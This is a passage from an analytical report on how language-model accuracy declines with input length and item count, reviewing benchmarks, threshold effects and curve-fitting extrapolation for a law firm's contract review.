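In most real work, N rises with L. The case that N causes most of the loss in accuracy rests largely on the five studies of steep decline that Arbuzov and colleagues re-examined. In one, GPT-4's accuracy at multiplication fell from 59% for three-digit numbers to 4% for four-digit numbers, although the question was only two digits longer. Another asked GPT-4o about whole novels. It scored 60% when one sentence was enough to answer the question and 42% when the answer depended on the whole book, but the study did not report results by length. In BABILong, accuracy fell sharply as the number of facts needed to answer a question rose from one to three, while most models handled single-fact questions well at lengths up to 4,000 tokens.

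BABILong also reports results for a system that searches the text first and gives the model only the passages it finds. Accuracy on single-fact questions stayed at 60% however long the text was. This is weak evidence that length is harmless, because the model's own input stayed short.

FLenQA and the experiment by Du and colleagues, which are not among the five studies, kept the evidence fixed and still found large declines, so the number of facts can't be the whole explanation. But Arbuzov and colleagues are right that a decline on longer inputs can't be attributed to length alone if those inputs also require more work.

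The opposite experiment keeps L fixed and raises N. Kutomanov describes one by Wang and Sun, in which a model reads a stream of updates to named values and must give the latest value for each name. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two names to below 5% with 46. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models, from a group that included GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on artificial tasks of 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply on harder tasks of the same length.

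Rodionov and colleagues tested the same problems with Shakespeare's plays added to the prompt and with a second, unrelated problem added instead. On the Olympiad problems, average accuracy across the five models was 76% for one problem alone, 70% after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, and 62% per problem when the prompt contained two. The second problem lowered accuracy by more than twice as much as the plays did. On the science questions, each change lowered accuracy by roughly six points.

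The two-problem result also shows that the per-item error rate can depend on N. Kutomanov gives a clearer example from Harada and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o to follow up to ten formatting instructions in one answer. The model followed a single instruction 94% of the time. If that rate held and errors were independent, it would follow all ten in 54% of its answers (0.94^10). It actually did so in 21%, because its success rate per instruction had dropped to 85%, and 0.85^10 is 20%. The independent-error formula worked well here, but only with an error rate measured at the larger N.

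Some of that drop may occur because the instructions conflict, since a word limit makes it harder to include ten paragraphs. Kutomanov avoided this with rules that can't conflict, such as replacing every "lake" with "stone" in a meaningless list of words. A program can check every replacement, and the tester can set the number of rules and the length of the text separately. In 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules before its success rate fell below 95%. When the rules covered every word in the text, its limit was 18 or 19 rules.

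The archive review requires following the same instruction for 2,000 clauses, so it is more like a long procedure than a long list of rules. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Even the longest procedure takes up only a page or two, so L stays small. Average accuracy fell from 63% on the shortest procedures to 20% on the longest. Among the ten models that usually showed their working, the share of steps completed before the first mistake fell from 89% to 28%.

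A constant error rate fitted to the 5-step result would predict 0.02% accuracy at 95 steps, but actual accuracy fell far less. One reason is that the average combines strong and weak models, and the strong ones account for most of the successes on long procedures. Seven of the ten models also reached the right answer in 12–20% of cases despite a wrong step. At 95 steps, 43% of the responses marked wrong contained no answer that the scoring program could read, so some of the failures had nothing to do with arithmetic.

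Work on agents suggests the same thing. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks of 2 to 32 steps, giving them their normal history, a compressed one or a padded one. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the normal history and 0.67 with the padded one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the normal rate, an agent that succeeds at 90% of two-step tasks would succeed at about 61% of 32-step tasks. Padding lowered success overall but didn't make the decline steeper. Compression did make it steeper, perhaps because it discarded information the agent needed later.

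*ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on restoring broken web applications that needed up to eight dependent repairs. From depth one to depth eight, the median prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens and the average score fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. Scores also fell with depth among runs with prompts of similar size. If each level of depth adds one equally hard repair, a constant error rate would give a score of 0.834^8, or 23.4%, at depth eight. The close match may be partly luck, since the score is an average over models of different ability, but it suggests that the longer prompts caused little of the drop.

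The evidence suggests that adding items hurts recent models' performance more than adding text does, at least up to about 100,000 tokens. So for the firm, asking one question about the archive is probably much safer than asking 2,000 in a single prompt.

### What padding leaves out

Padding is irrelevant by design, and a model can often recognize that. When Rodionov and colleagues read Qwen3-32B's reasoning, they found only brief remarks dismissing the plays used as padding. A model can't dismiss most of an archive this way. A definition in one contract may determine the meaning of a clause in another, and an amendment may replace a date given 300 pages earlier. Such extra text can improve an answer or spoil it, but a padding experiment mostly measures the harm.

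Some padding is also unlike anything a user would send. In one example from Du and colleagues, a model had to find x3, given that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model worked out that x2 was 100 but then wrote that it did not know x2. This shows that length can disrupt simple reasoning, but a model might do better with 25,000 tokens of ordinary prose, or worse if the prose contained other values for x2.

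The firm could run a more realistic experiment by joining the 100 test contracts it has already marked into one input of 400,000 tokens with 2,000 known answers. It could ask about one contract's 20 clauses in each prompt, with the other 99 contracts as padding, and compare the error rate with the original 1 in 100 to measure the effect of L. Asking about all 2,000 clauses in one prompt would then add the effect of N. The lawyers would have nothing new to read, and at $3.20 per prompt, the 101 prompts would cost about $320 plus the price of the output.

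Even this test would miss errors that arise from links between documents, because the test contracts don't amend one another or define one another's terms. To measure those errors, the firm would need long documents in which somebody had already traced the links.

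## Abrupt drops and thresholds

An abrupt drop occurs when accuracy falls much more steeply over a narrow range of input lengths than it did at shorter lengths. Suppose the law firm's model does well on inputs of up to 50,000 tokens and badly on anything longer. If the firm tested it only on 4,000-token contracts, the results might contain no sign of the drop.

A sharp drop in a model's score as inputs get longer can have several causes. The scoring method may exaggerate a small change. Rare errors may add up until a fully correct answer becomes unlikely. The model may get much worse at some length inside its context window, or it may reach a fixed limit on what it can read or write. People call all of these thresholds, but a short test can predict only some of them.

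### Thresholds created by marking

Suppose the model gets 99.9% of clauses right in inputs of 20 clauses, 99.7% in inputs of 200 and 99.5% in inputs of 2,000. If the firm counts an input as correct only when every clause is correct, and errors are independent, the score falls from 98% to 55% and then to 0.004%.

The firm can check for this by re-marking the same answers clause by clause. If the scores now fall gradually, the marking scheme caused the collapse. A firm that needs a flawless review still has a problem, but it could have predicted this from the per-clause error rates.

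Researchers have argued over this effect in relation to model size rather than input length. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then the score jumped. Wei and colleagues noted that all-or-nothing marking could make gradual improvement look like a jump, but they called this "at best an incomplete explanation" because jumps also occurred on classification tasks.

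Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that abrupt changes in performance come mainly from the choice of score. If token errors are independent, steady gains in accuracy per token produce uneven gains in perfect answers. For a five-token answer, as accuracy per token rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, but the average number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

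"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether abrupt jumps come from the scoring method, using GPT-3 models on two arithmetic tasks. The jumps became smooth improvements when the same answers were scored by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that would have to change to make the answer right. Adding more test questions also showed that small models that had seemed to score zero did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice scoring. In multiple-choice scoring, the score on a question jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the right option becomes the most likely one.

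Later work found limits to this argument. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that token edit distance correlated poorly with exact match on a word-unscrambling task, so a smooth curve for edit distance may not help predict exact match.

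Some thresholds also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two sets of multiple-choice exams during training. Performance rose sharply only after a model became good enough at predicting its training text, even when the researchers scored the probability it gave to the right option. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described it as contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly.

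Partial credit doesn't always remove a drop in scores with length either. Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, asked 12 models to work through the rules of simple abstract machines. Each question has several parts, such as how many steps the machine takes on a given string of symbols and what state it ends in. OpenAI's o3 got every part right on 28% of questions and averaged 56% with partial credit. Both kinds of score fell sharply as the strings grew longer, so all-or-nothing marking can't fully explain the drop. One early mistake can still make several parts of an answer wrong, though, and longer strings generally require more steps.

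### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

A model can also cross a real threshold in what it can do while its score on a short test barely changes. According to the formula from Sinha and colleagues, a model with accuracy p per item has a 50% chance of processing ln 0.5/ln p items without an error. That number is 69 items if p is 99%, 693 if p is 99.9% and 6,931 if p is 99.99%.

A model's chance of reviewing all 2,000 clauses in the firm's archive without an error is practically zero at 99% accuracy per clause, 14% at 99.9% and 82% at 99.99%. A test of 100 clauses would do little to distinguish a 99.9% model from a 99.99% model, since each would most likely get all 100 right.

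Sinha and colleagues found differences of this size among the leading models of 2025. They gave each model a list of words that each stood for a number in a dictionary, and asked for the total in a single answer. They then searched for the longest list length at which the model was right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed on lists of more than six words. Models that reasoned first could handle much longer lists. The last column of the table gives the error rate per word that would produce each result if errors were independent and never corrected.

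| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini's, but the implied accuracies per word are 99.99% and 99.81%.

To check whether a drop comes only from errors adding up, the firm can measure p on short inputs, calculate the length at which success should fall to 50%, and compare it with the length at which success actually does. If the drop comes much earlier than calculated, the error rate must have risen with length. This happened when models had to keep a running total over many turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have a 50% chance of getting through 69 turns, but the best model in that test fell below 50% within 15.

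A model's own earlier mistakes can raise its error rate, as the experiments with rewritten histories showed. Sinha and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of length by testing larger models. With a fully correct history, three models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but wrong totals in the history lowered their accuracy.

Once the model has made one mistake, others become more likely, so errors cluster and accuracy per item can fall steeply partway through a job. The firm could test whether earlier mistakes caused such a drop by correcting the model's answers up to some point and letting it continue. If the error rate on the next clauses returned to normal, the earlier mistakes were the cause. They can't explain why flawless runs become rare, because a run stops being flawless at its first mistake, which has no earlier mistake to cause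 it.

Deleting old turns from the history also helped. Doing so is safe when the model needs only the latest total, but a contract review may depend on a definition from hundreds of clauses earlier. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures of agents on three more realistic tests and judged that 20% to 48% resembled this pattern. That estimate is rough because it is often a matter of opinion which steps of such a task were wrong.

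### A drop at 43% of the context window

In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, Wang, Min and Zou (2026) report an abrupt drop in performance well inside a model's context window. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with a window of 128,000 tokens, on 1,000 reading-comprehension questions. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures word overlap with a reference answer, penalizing both missing and extra words.

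F1 averaged 0.565 for inputs that filled up to 40% of the context window. It fell from 0.556 at 40% to 0.302 at 50%, and averaged 0.278 beyond that. Wang and colleagues put the threshold at 43.2% of the window, or about 55,000 tokens, and advise users to stay below 40%.

The study used every document at its natural length because padding can disturb a model and cutting a document can remove the answer. The drawback is that the long and short inputs are different documents with different questions. All 500 short inputs came from SQuAD, whose questions are about single paragraphs, and all 500 long ones came from NarrativeQA, whose questions are about whole stories. A question about a whole story is probably harder than one about a paragraph, even for a reader who has no trouble with length.

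The switch from paragraphs to stories can't explain the drop by itself, because the NarrativeQA inputs begin at 20% of the window and fall on both sides of the 43% mark. But the stories may differ in difficulty. NarrativeQA contains both film scripts and books, and a script is usually shorter than a novel, so the inputs above 55,000 tokens may be mostly novels. Longer stories also tend to have more characters and events to keep apart. Wang and colleagues don't report separate results for scripts and books, so there is no way to tell how much of the drop comes from length.

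There are also problems with how they located the threshold:

- They looked for it only between 30% and 60% of the window, so they could not have found one at 20% or 70%.
- They used five detection methods, which agreed closely, but four of the five choose candidates with the same filter.
- Before the search, they removed every answer with a score of exactly 0 or 1. Their scoring gives a 1 to any answer that contains the reference answer, so this step threw out the clearest successes as well as the complete failures.
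- The paper gives inconsistent lengths for the SQuAD inputs, 5–10% of the window in one place and less than 1% in another.

The paper also gives a theoretical prediction, based on how the model encodes token positions, that the threshold is at 49% of the window. But its formula multiplies that length by 0.4 to 0.5, which would put the threshold at roughly 20–25%.

Despite these caveats, the drop remains. The average score on the longer documents was about half that on the shorter ones, a gap too large for the search procedure to have produced. The paper also lists thresholds between 35% and 50% for versions of the test with padded or truncated documents. These would be good evidence that length causes the drop, but the paper doesn't give the scores they are based on.

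A better test would keep the questions and change the length. Researchers could pad stories of 30,000 tokens to 70,000, and cut stories of 70,000 tokens to the 30,000 around the answer. If length causes the drop, the model should score much worse on the padded stories than on the originals, and much better on the cut ones. An easier check is to give the same documents to a model with a much larger context window. If its accuracy also drops at 55,000 tokens, the documents are the more likely cause. Even a well-established threshold for one model would be a poor guide to others, since the models in ATLAS diverged beyond 128,000 tokens.

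### Hard limits on reading and writing

Other drops have a more definite cause. Developers train a model on texts up to some maximum length, and the model may fail completely on anything longer. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on 13 tasks, most of them artificial, such as finding several needles or listing the most common words in a text. DBRX, an open model with a claimed limit of 32,000 tokens, averaged 95% at 4,000 tokens, 63% at 32,000, 2% at 64,000 and zero at 128,000. Three other models with the same claimed limit scored zero at 64,000.

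Hsieh and colleagues also compared versions of one model with different maximum training lengths. Accuracy dropped abruptly once inputs exceeded a version's maximum. Below it, accuracy fell almost linearly with the logarithm of input length, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. A curve fitted below the maximum would therefore look very reliable but would not predict the drop.

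Models don't always fail completely on inputs longer than those they were trained on. The developers of Qwen2 72B trained it on up to 32,000 tokens and used a technique that lets it handle longer inputs at run time. Its average score was 94% at 32,000 tokens, 80% at 64,000 and 54% at 128,000.

A hard limit of this kind should appear at the same number of tokens whatever the task, while a limit caused by accumulating errors moves when the task has fewer items. To tell them apart, the firm can run a simple needle test on both sides of the suspected limit. If the model can't find even one obvious sentence beyond 64,000 tokens, the number of clauses isn't causing the failure.

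Models also have a limit on how much they can write. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts a million tokens but writes at most 64,000, according to specifications listed by Dong and colleagues. At 30 tokens per answer, a review of 2,000 clauses takes 60,000 tokens and just fits. A review of 2,500 clauses would lose more than 300 answers at the end, and even more if the model's reasoning counts towards the limit. If the firm marks missing answers as wrong, accuracy will seem to fall at about 2,100 clauses, even if every answer the model gave is right.

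Attempts to prevent errors can make a model reach its context limit sooner. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their earlier totals at every turn. Google's Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes in the checks.

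Output limits are the easiest cause to identify. The firm can check whether the answers stop partway through, and it can split the review into two requests. If the missing answers then appear, the model had reached its output limit.

### Effective context length depends on the cutoff

Effective context length summarizes a model's scores across input lengths as one number, which makes a gradual decline look like a threshold. Hsieh and colleagues define it as the longest tested input at which a model's average score is above 85.6%, the average score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, on inputs of 4,000 tokens. They chose this cutoff as a convenient reference point, and nothing in particular happens to a model when its score falls below it.

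Hsieh and colleagues tested each model at 4,000 tokens and at every doubling up to 128,000. Readers can use the published scores to work out the effective length for other cutoffs.

| Model | 95% cutoff | 90% cutoff | 85.6% cutoff (RULER) | 80% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
| Qwen2 72B | 8,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
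| GLM4 9B | Below 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |

GPT-4's effective length ranges from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, depending on the cutoff. The cutoff can also change which model looks better. Qwen2 72B has twice the effective length of GLM4 9B at a 90% cutoff, but a quarter of it at 80%.

Comparing a model's effective length at different cutoffs is also a quick way to check for an abrupt drop. For Qwen2 72B, any cutoff from 80% to 90% gives an effective length of 32,000 tokens, because its score falls by 14 points when the input doubles to 64,000 tokens. GPT-4's effective length doubles with each lower cutoff in the table, which suggests a gradual decline.

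*Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, by nrehiew, defines effective context length on the LongCodeEdit test as the longest input at which performance remains "high and stable", with no numerical cutoff. The test gives a model a long series of Python functions, and the model must find the one that contains subtle bugs and repair it so that it passes its tests. By this definition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 reached 128,000 tokens, the longest input in the test. Claude Sonnet 4 reached between 64,000 and 128,000, and Grok 4 Fast, which accepts two million tokens, reached between 32,000 and 64,000.

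"High and stable" is a judgement, so another reader of the same chart could choose different lengths. The samples are also small, with 20 problems for each range of lengths. A model that solves 18 of 20 could have a true success rate from about 68% to 99%, so a fall from 18 to 15 might be chance.

A model's effective length depends as much on the difficulty of the task as on the cutoff. The best models solved about 90% of the standard problems at shorter lengths. In a harder version, nrehiew left out the test cases and filled the space with more functions, and models scored only 60–70% at 8,000 tokens. With a cutoff of 80%, their effective length on the harder version would be below 8,000 tokens, although two of them had reached 128,000 on the standard one.

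Effective lengths from published tests also tend to be based on a much lower standard of accuracy than professional work requires. If errors are independent, the longest list GPT-5 can handle falls from 2,176 words at 80% accuracy to 98 words at 99%. RULER's standard of 85.6% would allow 288 wrong answers in the firm's archive of 2,000 clauses.

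## Curves fitted on short inputs and tested on longer ones

Unlike an effective context length, a fitted curve gives an expected error rate at every length, including untested ones. But many different curves can fit the same results on short inputs.

Suppose the law firm's model gets 0.5% of clauses wrong in single contracts of 4,000 tokens, and 0.6% when the firm joins ten contracts into one 40,000-token input. Three simple curves match both results exactly but give very different predictions for the 400,000-token archive of 2,000 clauses.

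| Assumption | Error rate at 400,000 tokens | Expected errors in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| The rate rises by 0.1 points with each tenfold increase in length | 0.7% | 14 |
| The rate rises by 0.1 points with every 36,000 tokens | 1.6% | 32 |
| The rate rises by a fifth with every 36,000 tokens | 3.7% | 74 |

### Fitting a curve and freezing it

The easiest check on a curve is how closely it matches the results used to fit it, and all three curves above match theirs exactly. A harder check is to leave out one length, fit the curve to the others and predict the missing result. If the firm had results at 4,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens, it could leave out the middle one. This tests the curve within the measured range, but the firm needs predictions outside it.

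In a short-to-long test, researchers fit a curve to results on short inputs, then compare its predictions with results on longer inputs without refitting it. They usually report the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and result. An RMSE of 5 points means that predictions typically miss by about 5 percentage points. Researchers may also report R², the share of the variation in the results that the predictions account for. On new data, R² can fall below zero, which means the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average of the new results every time.

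If researchers try five curves and recommend the one that did best on the long inputs, its error on those inputs is no longer a fair estimate of how well it would do next time. This is true even if they fixed each curve's parameters before the test, because they still used the long results to choose among the curves.

### A law for prompts filled with worked examples

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that predicts a model's score from the computing power used to train it and the length of its input:

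score = [1 − exp(−A(C/C₀)^a)] × [1 − exp(−B(L/L₀)^b)] × penalty

The first factor depends on C, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It rises from 0 towards 1 as C grows, but more and more slowly. The second factor rises in the same way with L, the input length. The penalty is close to 1 while the input fits in the model's context window and drops to almost 0 when it doesn't. (The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, which would reverse the penalty.) Montgomery and colleagues multiplied the factors because a model that can't do a task gains little from a longer prompt, however helpful the prompt is.

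The other six symbols are numbers that they fitted separately for each task. A and C₀ affect the score only in combination, as do B and L₀, so there are effectively four numbers to fit. Whatever values these numbers take, the second factor can only rise or level off as the input grows, so the formula assumes that a longer input never lowers the score until it exceeds the context window.

To test it, Montgomery and colleagues used 12 versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Six had 7 billion parameters and six had 13 billion, with context windows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The 6,550 test questions covered arithmetic, common sense and translation into English. Every question was at most 256 tokens long, and the researchers lengthened the prompts with up to 511 worked examples of the same kind of task. This gave 65,500 test instances, or ten per question.

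They then fitted the formula again using only results from prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, and used it to predict the results for longer prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.017 for arithmetic, 0.067 for common sense and 0.006 for translation. When they had fitted the formula to all the data, the average errors were 0.010, 0.037 and 0.007.

These errors are small partly because the scores were low. With the published numbers, the highest arithmetic score the formula allows is about 0.13 for the smaller model and 0.16 for the larger, so an error of 0.017 is more than a tenth of the maximum. Some of the predictions were also easy. Four of the 12 versions had windows below 10,000 tokens, so every long prompt exceeded their limit and the correct prediction was a score near zero. The formula can predict this because it includes a penalty for prompts beyond the window, whose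 size is known in advance because the developer publishes it. In a separate fit on arithmetic, leaving out the penalty raised the error on those prompts from 0.014 to 0.104.

The main limitation is that the added text was worked examples, which help the model. The first few improved its answers a lot and later ones added little, so above 10,000 tokens the formula mostly had to predict that scores would stay level.

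The same 12 versions did much worse when they had to find information in a long text. On RULER, the set of mostly artificial tasks described earlier, the smaller model with a 128,000-token window scored 78% at 4,000 tokens, 44% at 32,000 and 13% at 128,000. The larger one's score fell from 82% to 48% and then 16%. All these inputs fitted in the window, so the formula would have predicted no decline. The firm's archive is more like RULER than a prompt full of worked examples, because the model doesn't learn how to read one clause from the other 1,999.

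*Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports another successful extrapolation, in which the added text was meant to help. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answered questions using worked examples and documents from a search system. The researchers used a formula that related the model's score to the number of documents, examples and rounds of searching. When they fitted the formula on budgets of up to 128,000 tokens and applied it at a million, the results differed from the best they found by 2.8% on average. When they extrapolated from one million to five million tokens, spread over several calls to the model, the difference was 5.6%.

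Extrapolating from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens was harder, although the jump was smaller. Up to 32,000 tokens it was best to put everything in one prompt, while at 128,000 it was better to search and answer in several rounds. A curve fitted to results from the first method gave little basis for predicting results from the second. The comparison also seems to be between the score from the formula's recommended settings and the best score from any settings. If so, it shows that the formula is good for choosing settings, but not whether it can forecast an error rate.

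### Counting records in a long text

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, ran a short-to-long test in which the added text was irrelevant. They inserted between 1 and 20 sentences such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86" into Paul Graham's essays and asked models for the exact number of such records. They set the number of records (N) and the length of the text (L) independently, so they could measure the effect of each.

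They tested 12 models or pairs of models on texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, both with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, a model typically listed the records one by one before giving the total. For this mode they proposed the formula:

chance of a correct total = (1 − α)(1 − γ_L)^N

N is the number of records, γ_L is the chance of failing on a given record in a text of length L, and α allows for failures unrelated to the number of records. Apart from α, this is the flawless-rate formula with an error rate that depends on length.

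The formula predicted accuracy well for record counts that were left out of the fit. With γ_L fitted separately at each of 17 lengths up to 100,000 tokens, the RMSE was 7.7 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and 5.8 for Google's Gemma-4-31B. But these separate fits can't predict accuracy at an untested length, so Shan and colleagues tried five rules for how γ_L changes with L.

In the table, q₀ is the success rate per record at 1,000 tokens. The variables x and z both rescale length to run from 0 at 1,000 tokens to 1 at 100,000, x linearly and z logarithmically. r and b set how fast success declines. The last rule is based on attention dilution and uses the target's share of attention as the chance of success. The "within" columns give the RMSE when the researchers left out one length at a time between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens. For the "frozen" columns, they fitted the curve on that whole range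 and tested it at nine lengths from 25,000 to 100,000.

| Success rate per record, 1 − γ_L | Qwen within | Qwen frozen | Gemma within | Gemma frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀(1 − rx) | 2.3 | 44.0 | 2.7 | 18.4 |
| q₀(1 − rz) | 2.9 | 56.0 | 3.1 | 28.4 |
| q₀e^(−bx) | 2.3 | 44.1 | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| q₀e^(−bz) | 2.9 | 56.0 | 3.1 | 28.4 |
| q₀/(1 + bx) | 2.3 | 44.3 | 2.7 | 18.6 |

For Qwen, the best curve was off by 2.3 points within the short range and by 44.0 points beyond it, where its R² was −0.54. The two logarithmic curves, which rise most slowly at long lengths, did worst for both models, which suggests that the predictions were generally too optimistic.

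The frozen curves were still better than assuming no change, but they captured far too little of the decline to be useful for planning. The published averages imply that Qwen's accuracy fell from 98% on the short texts to about 50% on the long ones, and Gemma's from 99% to about 78%. Predicting that each model would keep its short-text average would have given an RMSE of about 60 points for Qwen and 31 for Gemma.

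### Why the frozen curves failed

One reason is that the short results contained hardly any decline to fit. Qwen made about 67 mistakes in 3,360 attempts on the short texts and Gemma about 40. Those few mistakes, spread over 8 lengths and 14 record counts, had to determine all three numbers in each curve. Fitting the short results to within 2 or 3 points was no evidence that a curve had the right shape, because almost any nearly flat curve would have fitted as well.

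R² can be misleading here. For Gemma, it rose from 0.20 within the short range to 0.33 on the long texts, although the RMSE grew almost sevenfold. Accuracy barely varied on the short texts but varied a great deal on the long ones, so even a poor prediction could account for some of the variation there.

Scores that stay flat on shorter inputs sometimes stay flat on longer ones. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested OpenAI models on visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI test, with other puzzles added to pad the prompt. As the prompt grew from 99,000 to 791,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's score went from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant. A forecast of no change would have been right to within four points over this eightfold increase in length. The same forecast failed badly for Qwen over a fivefold increase,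 so a flat curve doesn't show how much longer inputs can get before scores change.

The limit on the models' output also contributed. Shan and colleagues stopped each response after 4,096 tokens, including the reasoning, and marked unfinished responses as wrong. When a text of 100,000 tokens contained a single record, Qwen gave the right answer in 14 of 30 attempts, ran out of tokens in 12, and gave a wrong total in four. Without reasoning, it got 22 right. A higher limit might not have helped much, since the model was repeating itself in nine of the 12 unfinished responses. But unfinished responses may not follow the same curve as missed records, and the fitted γ_L combines both kinds of failure.

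Qwen had a further problem because its native context window is 32,768 tokens. It needs an extension method called YaRN, which rescales how the model encodes token positions, to handle longer inputs properly. The main test ran without YaRN, and seven of its nine long texts exceeded the native window. A curve fitted on inputs of up to 20,000 tokens can't account for a limit at 32,768, for the reasons given earlier about hard limits. Shan and colleagues also had results with YaRN enabled, but they didn't report a frozen prediction for them, and the two runs differed in other settings.

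The 44.0-point error is therefore a poor estimate of how badly extrapolation fails in normal use. Gemma's 18.4-point error is probably a better estimate, though Gemma had the same output limit and the researchers tested its short and long texts in separate batches. An error of that size would still be too large for most purposes.

The curves also had the wrong shape for Qwen. When the researchers fitted them on the full range up to 100,000 tokens, leaving out one length at a time, the best RMSE was 15.5 points for Qwen and 7.0 for Gemma. Most of the predicted lengths had measured results on both sides, so extrapolating too far can't explain the errors. A smooth curve with three parameters may be unable to fit a model's results both inside and beyond its native context window.

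Models whose accuracy had already begun to fall in the short range would make a more informative test. Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, averaged 79% on the short texts, which gives a curve a much larger decline to fit. Shan and colleagues didn't test it beyond 20,000 tokens, but anyone with their data could fit a curve to its results up to 5,000 tokens and predict those from 8,000 to 20,000. This would show whether frozen curves do better when the decline has already begun in the results used to fit them.

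### From 64 log lines to 256

Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, tried that with weaker models and a task on which accuracy fell early. A model read a log of events that granted, withdrew or restored a service's permission to write to a database, then decided whether the service could currently write to it. The logs came in pairs that differed only in the order or one detail of the decisive events, so that the right answer was to approve in one and refuse in the other.

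The length variable, T, is the number of numbered lines in the log. It differs from both the token count and the item count, since about two thirds of the lines were filler and only a few affected the answer. A log of 256 lines is about 7,000 tokens, which is shorter than two of the firm's contracts combined. The curves were fitted on logs of 8 to 64 lines, so the inputs used for fitting were at most about 1,800 tokens.

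Guo and Guo scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model leans more towards refusing a case it should refuse than one it should approve. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They fitted five curves to the scores up to T = 64 and used them to predict those at 128 and 256. The table gives predicted minus actual AUC at 256 lines, so a positive number means the curve overestimated the score.

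| Curve fitted on up to 64 lines | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay to chance | −0.017 | −0.010 | −0.154 |
| Exponential decay to a fitted floor | −0.017 | +0.108 | −0.066 |
| Exponential decay of the gap between approve and refuse scores | −0.019 | −0.016 | −0.165 |
| Interference that builds up with each line | +0.059 | +0.075 | −0.051 |
| Power law | +0.057 | +0.094 | −0.041 |

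For the two Qwen models, exponential decay to chance predicted the AUC at 256 lines to within 0.02, although it was off by 0.06 for the larger model at 128 lines. For Microsoft's phi-4, the same curve predicted an AUC of about 0.53 at 256 lines, which is close to guessing, but the model scored 0.68. Its score had fallen to 0.66 by 128 lines and then levelled off. The power law was the most accurate curve for phi-4 at 256 lines but one of the least accurate for the Qwen models.

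These results show that extrapolation can work over a fourfold increase in length if the short range includes a real decline, but not that anyone could have picked the right curve beforehand. Guo and Guo added the floor to their model after seeing that the data required it, and the floor made the prediction for Qwen2.5-14B much worse.

The curve that fits short results best may not be the one that best predicts longer ones. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) fitted four curves to the results of small models trained on artificial sequences, which predicted the next symbol better as they saw more examples. A logistic curve had the smallest average error when fitted to all the data, but when the curves were fitted to only the first 5% of each set of results, one derived from a theory of how the models learn from examples best predicted the other 95%. This favours curves based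 on a theory, but the evidence comes from small models trained on artificial data, and the added examples were again helpful.

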